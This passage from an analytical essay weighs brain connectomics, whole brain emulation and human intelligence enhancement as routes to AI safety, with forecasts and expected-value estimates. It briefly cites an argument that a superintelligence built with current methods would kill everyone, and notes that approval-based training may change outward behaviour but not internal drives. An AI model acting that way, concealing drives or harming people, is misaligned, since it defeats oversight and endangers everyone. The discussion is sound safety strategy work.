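Byrnes agrees that a project to emulate a whole person would probably do more harm than good. However, he argued for connectomics, the mapping of the brain's wiring, in 2023 and still defends it.

Byrnes thinks the cortex and several other brain regions run large learning algorithms, and that people who understood these could soon build superhuman AI. The hypothalamus and brainstem instead contain the circuits for innate drives, including hunger and the social instincts that he believes lie behind compassion and morality. If AI developers ever have to design drives for a brain-like AI, they will need to know how the human ones work. He therefore hopes researchers will understand the drives first and the learning algorithms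 much later.

Byrnes expects a connectome to help more with understanding innate drives than with understanding the cortex. In the cortex, it mainly shows what one animal has learned rather than how it learns, and biologists have already published tens of thousands of papers on the mouse cortex. The circuits for innate drives consist of a few thousand small groups of neurons, each with its own function. Byrnes estimates that researchers carefully describe about ten of these groups a year. At that rate, 3,000 groups would take 300 years. A complete map would help researchers choose which groups to study first.

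Marblestone and Payne make a similar case in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*. They note that existing cubic-millimetre maps of cortex leave out the deep structures most relevant to reward, self-control and social behaviour. Developers train language models partly on people's approval or disapproval of the models' answers, which shapes outward behaviour but may leave internal drives unchanged. Byrnes says he played some role in the essay's creation, so it is not fully independent support for his view.

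Benson-Tilsen was less sure about connectomics than about emulation. He worried that a published mouse connectome would make a partial emulation easier to build, and that someone could enlarge the model of the mouse's cortex and train it into a powerful AI. Many people had already justified risky AI research by citing its benefits for safety, and he thought the results had been bad. Even if a few such projects are worthwhile, their funders may be unable to tell which ones.

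Byrnes replied that past failures are a reason to examine each proposal sceptically, not to reject all of them. He would accept a very small chance of hastening AI in return for knowledge that safety researchers need. His approach usefully distinguishes between projects, but a whole-brain map would include the cortex, and its makers could not control how others used it. The benefits would also come late, since he imagines a basic map of the human brain in about 2040, or in 2050 or later if funding is short.

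### If human-level AI comes first

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* concludes that emulation is very unlikely to come before advanced AI. It cites Max Schons, who co-wrote the 2025 report on brain emulation. If researchers emulate a small animal brain, he thinks the first human emulation might follow in the late 2040s and cost tens of billions of dollars. He added that it could take 20 to 50 years longer.

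Forecast timelines for AI are much shorter. According to the 2026 memo, human-level AI will probably arrive within five to ten years, and is expected within 20. The memo uses a forecast in which the world's stock of AI chips grows from the equivalent of 18 million H100s at the end of 2025 to 40 million at the end of 2026 and 100 million at the end of 2027.

Human-level AI could speed up emulation, but the remaining work would still take about a year or more. Experiments to discover or confirm the rules of learning would take three to twelve months. Testing the method on a mouse and scanning a human would each take another two to four months. AI would keep improving during that time, and by the time the first emulation was ready, it could probably do almost any intellectual work better and at a small fraction of the cost. At the 2019 workshop, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds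 work on AI risk, made a similar comparison when he said that little could have been done to help horses compete with cars.

Emulations would then be useful only for work that specifically required a human. A project might copy trusted people to supervise AI, but biological humans with AI tools could do this more cheaply. The project might instead gradually enhance an emulation into a superintelligence with human values. Other developers would then have to stop improving their own AI while they waited, even though it was already better than the emulation and easier to modify. Researchers might also study an emulation as a working example of human values, but they can already interview living people, and language models have learned a great deal about human values from human writing.

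These objections matter less if governments halt AI development. The memo estimates a 10 per cent chance that emulations would provide a safety benefit that nothing cheaper could provide and, if so, a 10 per cent chance that a halt would be politically possible. Multiplying these gives a 1 per cent chance that emulation matters much to the AI transition. Both estimates are guesses, and someone who thought a halt much more likely would value emulation research correspondingly more.

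The memo also estimates what early investment would achieve in that world. Suppose emulation takes *T* months from the start of the halt, and the halt has a constant chance *h* of collapsing each month. Finishing Δ months earlier makes a difference only if the halt would otherwise have collapsed during those months. The probability is about

*h* Δ e⁻ʰᵀ

This probability is small if the halt is very stable, because the emulations would arrive in time anyway, and also if it is very fragile, because they would arrive too late either way. It peaks at Δ/(e*T*), when *h* = 1/*T*. If *T* is 12 months and $100 million brings emulation forward by 0.3 months, the maximum is about 0.9 per cent.

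The memo uses 0.3 per cent as a more typical value and assumes that having emulations in time would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points. Multiplying these by the 1 per cent chance of such a world gives a reduction in risk of about three in a million for the $100 million.

This calculation assumes that AI has already reached human level when the halt begins and can help complete the emulation. If governments stopped AI development earlier, scientists would have to do the work themselves, so *T* might be decades and the halt would have to last much longer. Money spent now would probably achieve more in that case, because later AI systems would not make the early research obsolete.

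### Raising human intelligence during a halt

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI call for an early halt to advanced AI development. They argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. An international ban would prevent this for a time, but people would still not know how to build a safe one. They suggest using the time to increase human intelligence, in the hope that enhanced researchers could solve a problem too hard for people today.

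Benson-Tilsen also favours enhancement while society holds back AI. He expects people's successors to share human values because they would still be human, and thinks giving good values to a new kind of mind would be a different and much harder task. He supports most neuroscience, especially work that might help raise intelligence. He would even accept some risk of revealing how the brain works in order to develop implants that raise intelligence, though he doesn't see how implants would do this.

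Enhancement has an important advantage over emulation during a halt, because a model of how the cortex learns might help programmers build an AI, while a better polygenic score would not. But a commenter on Benson-Tilsen's post noted that emulation gives faster feedback. Researchers could immediately compare an emulated mouse with a real one, but would have to wait years to give an enhanced child even the first tests. The commenter added that even if enhancement came first, the enhanced people should probably work on a faithful emulation before any other human-level AI.

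The main objection is that the children would grow up too late. An embryo chosen at the end of 2026 could become a 25-year-old researcher in 2052. If human-level AI arrived between 2031 and 2036, the child would be about four to nine years old. Benson-Tilsen thinks human-level AI will probably take more than 20 years, but he assumed that nobody else agreed. Byrnes put the chance of that at slightly less than half. Even on Byrnes's estimate, enhanced people would have a substantial chance of reaching adulthood in time to help.

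A halt would make this more likely only if it lasted. A halt with a 5 per cent chance of collapsing each year would have a 28 per cent chance of lasting 25 years, and one with a 1 per cent chance would have a 78 per cent chance. Benson-Tilsen thinks treaties, professional norms and social stigma could delay AI considerably, though not forever. Byrnes doubts that they could stop basic research, which needs little equipment. He notes that countries still allow basic research that might make uranium enrichment cheap or help someone create a plague. He also expects people working on new kinds of AI to say, and believe, that their research is a safer alternative to language models.

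Another objection is that enhanced people might do better research on AI as well as on safety, which Byrnes thinks would leave the world in much the same position. Bostrom suggested in 2014 that enhancement might help safety more, because developers can often improve AI by trial and error but may have to solve the problem of controlling a superintelligence before they can safely test one. Safety therefore depends more on foresight, which greater intelligence might improve. This is plausible, but enhancement would help only if enough enhanced people work on safety and the rest do not rush ahead with AI.

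Byrnes does not want AI safety researchers to wait for enhanced people. Their work would give enhanced people a better starting point, and would still be useful if enhancement failed or AI arrived too soon. Some of that work, such as developing methods to map a human brain, could take decades, so he thinks it should begin now.
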